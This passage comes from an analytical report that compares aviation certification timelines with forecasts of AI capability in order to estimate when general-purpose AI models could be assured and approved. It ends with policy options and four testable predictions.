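The three years of service experience are the easiest part of the calculation to dispute, because popular models accumulate hours of use quickly. If one year were enough, the middle case would move from mid-2036 to mid-2034, even if engineering went no faster. But the model in use at the end of that year would probably not be the one in use at the start. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires developers to work out which evidence still holds even when they change only the computer that runs a trained model. Companies would need a similar way to carry evidence from one model to the next, which is the problem the FDA spent 5.7 years on.

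### What others have forecast

Official timetables are the closest things to published forecasts, and they are more optimistic than the middle case. The EU's date for high-risk uses is December 2027, by which time companies are supposed to have harmonised standards to follow. This matches the fast case's date for a standard. However, the EU standards mostly concern particular uses, such as hiring, and meeting them would not show that a general-purpose model is safe.

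In 2023, EASA expected to finish its guidance on Level 3 AI, the kind an autonomous aircraft would need, by 2028. Its Level 2 guidance took 1.4 times as long as the agency had forecast. If the Level 3 guidance overran by the same ratio, it would be finished in early 2031, more than 12 years after the task force started work.

The suppliers' forecasts were worse. Hughes (2023), in *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first*, reported that Avidyne, Daedalean's American partner, aimed to certify the two companies' traffic detector that year. Neither company has announced an approval, five years after the application described in Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*. A product can therefore spend as long in certification as the industry takes to write its standard. If advanced AI took five years instead of 1.5 to get from a standard to a first approval, routine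 approvals in the middle case would move to 2040.

### Forecasts of what AI can do

Forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly erred in the opposite direction. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

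In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. By the measure used for aircraft, his forecast has a slip ratio of less than 0.3, because models passed 32 per cent in less than a third of the time he allowed.

Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a person three hours 80 per cent of the time, but it reached that level by April. The largest error was about famous unsolved problems. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

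Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found that when they promised something in six months, a good forecast was six to 18 months. That is a slip ratio of between 1 and 3, compared with a median of 1.8 for the five piloted aircraft programmes. People forecasting their own products seem to be too optimistic in both industries, even when outsiders are too pessimistic about AI.

Todd covers a short period of unusually fast progress, and other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median prediction for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent; the actual score was 40.7. The forecasters still tended to underestimate progress. Their predictions were about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 too low on a cybersecurity test.

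Todd and most other forecasters, however, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Those effects depend on how quickly employers reorganise their work, and assurance similarly depends on how quickly committees, agencies and legislatures act. The aircraft record is therefore a better guide to assurance than the benchmark scores, even though assurance and the benchmarks both concern AI.

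### Early capability, late assurance

Suppose a government expects a powerful new kind of AI at the end of 2030, four years from now, and plans to have a way of assuring it ready at the same time. If the AI takes half as long as forecast, it will arrive at the end of 2028. If assurance takes 1.8 times as long as planned, as certification did for the median aircraft, it will be ready in early 2034, more than five years after the AI arrives.

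Standards for advanced AI may also lag behind the technology. Todd lists reinforcement learning among the four main drivers of recent progress. The first issue of ED-324 excludes it, and EUROCAE does not plan to publish even an analysis of the additions needed until June 2027. That exclusion makes sense for a cockpit warning system, but in a standard for advanced AI it would rule out most of the leading models.

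A government that expects such a gap can prepare with measures that do not depend on mature assurance, such as restricting what models may do where mistakes are irreversible or requiring companies to report incidents. Regulators took a similar approach to drones, limiting their weight and where they could fly for years before anyone had a general method for approving them. The government could instead wait for the assurance before allowing a model's release, as aviation regulators do, but it would then go several years without the model's benefits while developers elsewhere carried on.

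### How to tell if the estimate is wrong

The middle case implies four predictions that anyone can check:

1. Neither EASA nor the FAA will announce an approval based on ED-324 before July 2028. An earlier approval would mean that the step from a standard to a first product is shorter than 1.5 years, at least for simple functions.
2. No government will accept compliance with a technical standard as enough to show that a general-purpose model is safe before the end of 2029. If one does, the middle case is too slow by at least two years.
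3. No regulator will have made approvals of general-purpose models routine, by the definition above, before the end of 2032. If one has, the fast case was the better guide.
4. A public body, or an assessor acting for it, will have approved at least one general-purpose model under an agreed standard by the end of 2034. If none has, the middle case was too optimistic.
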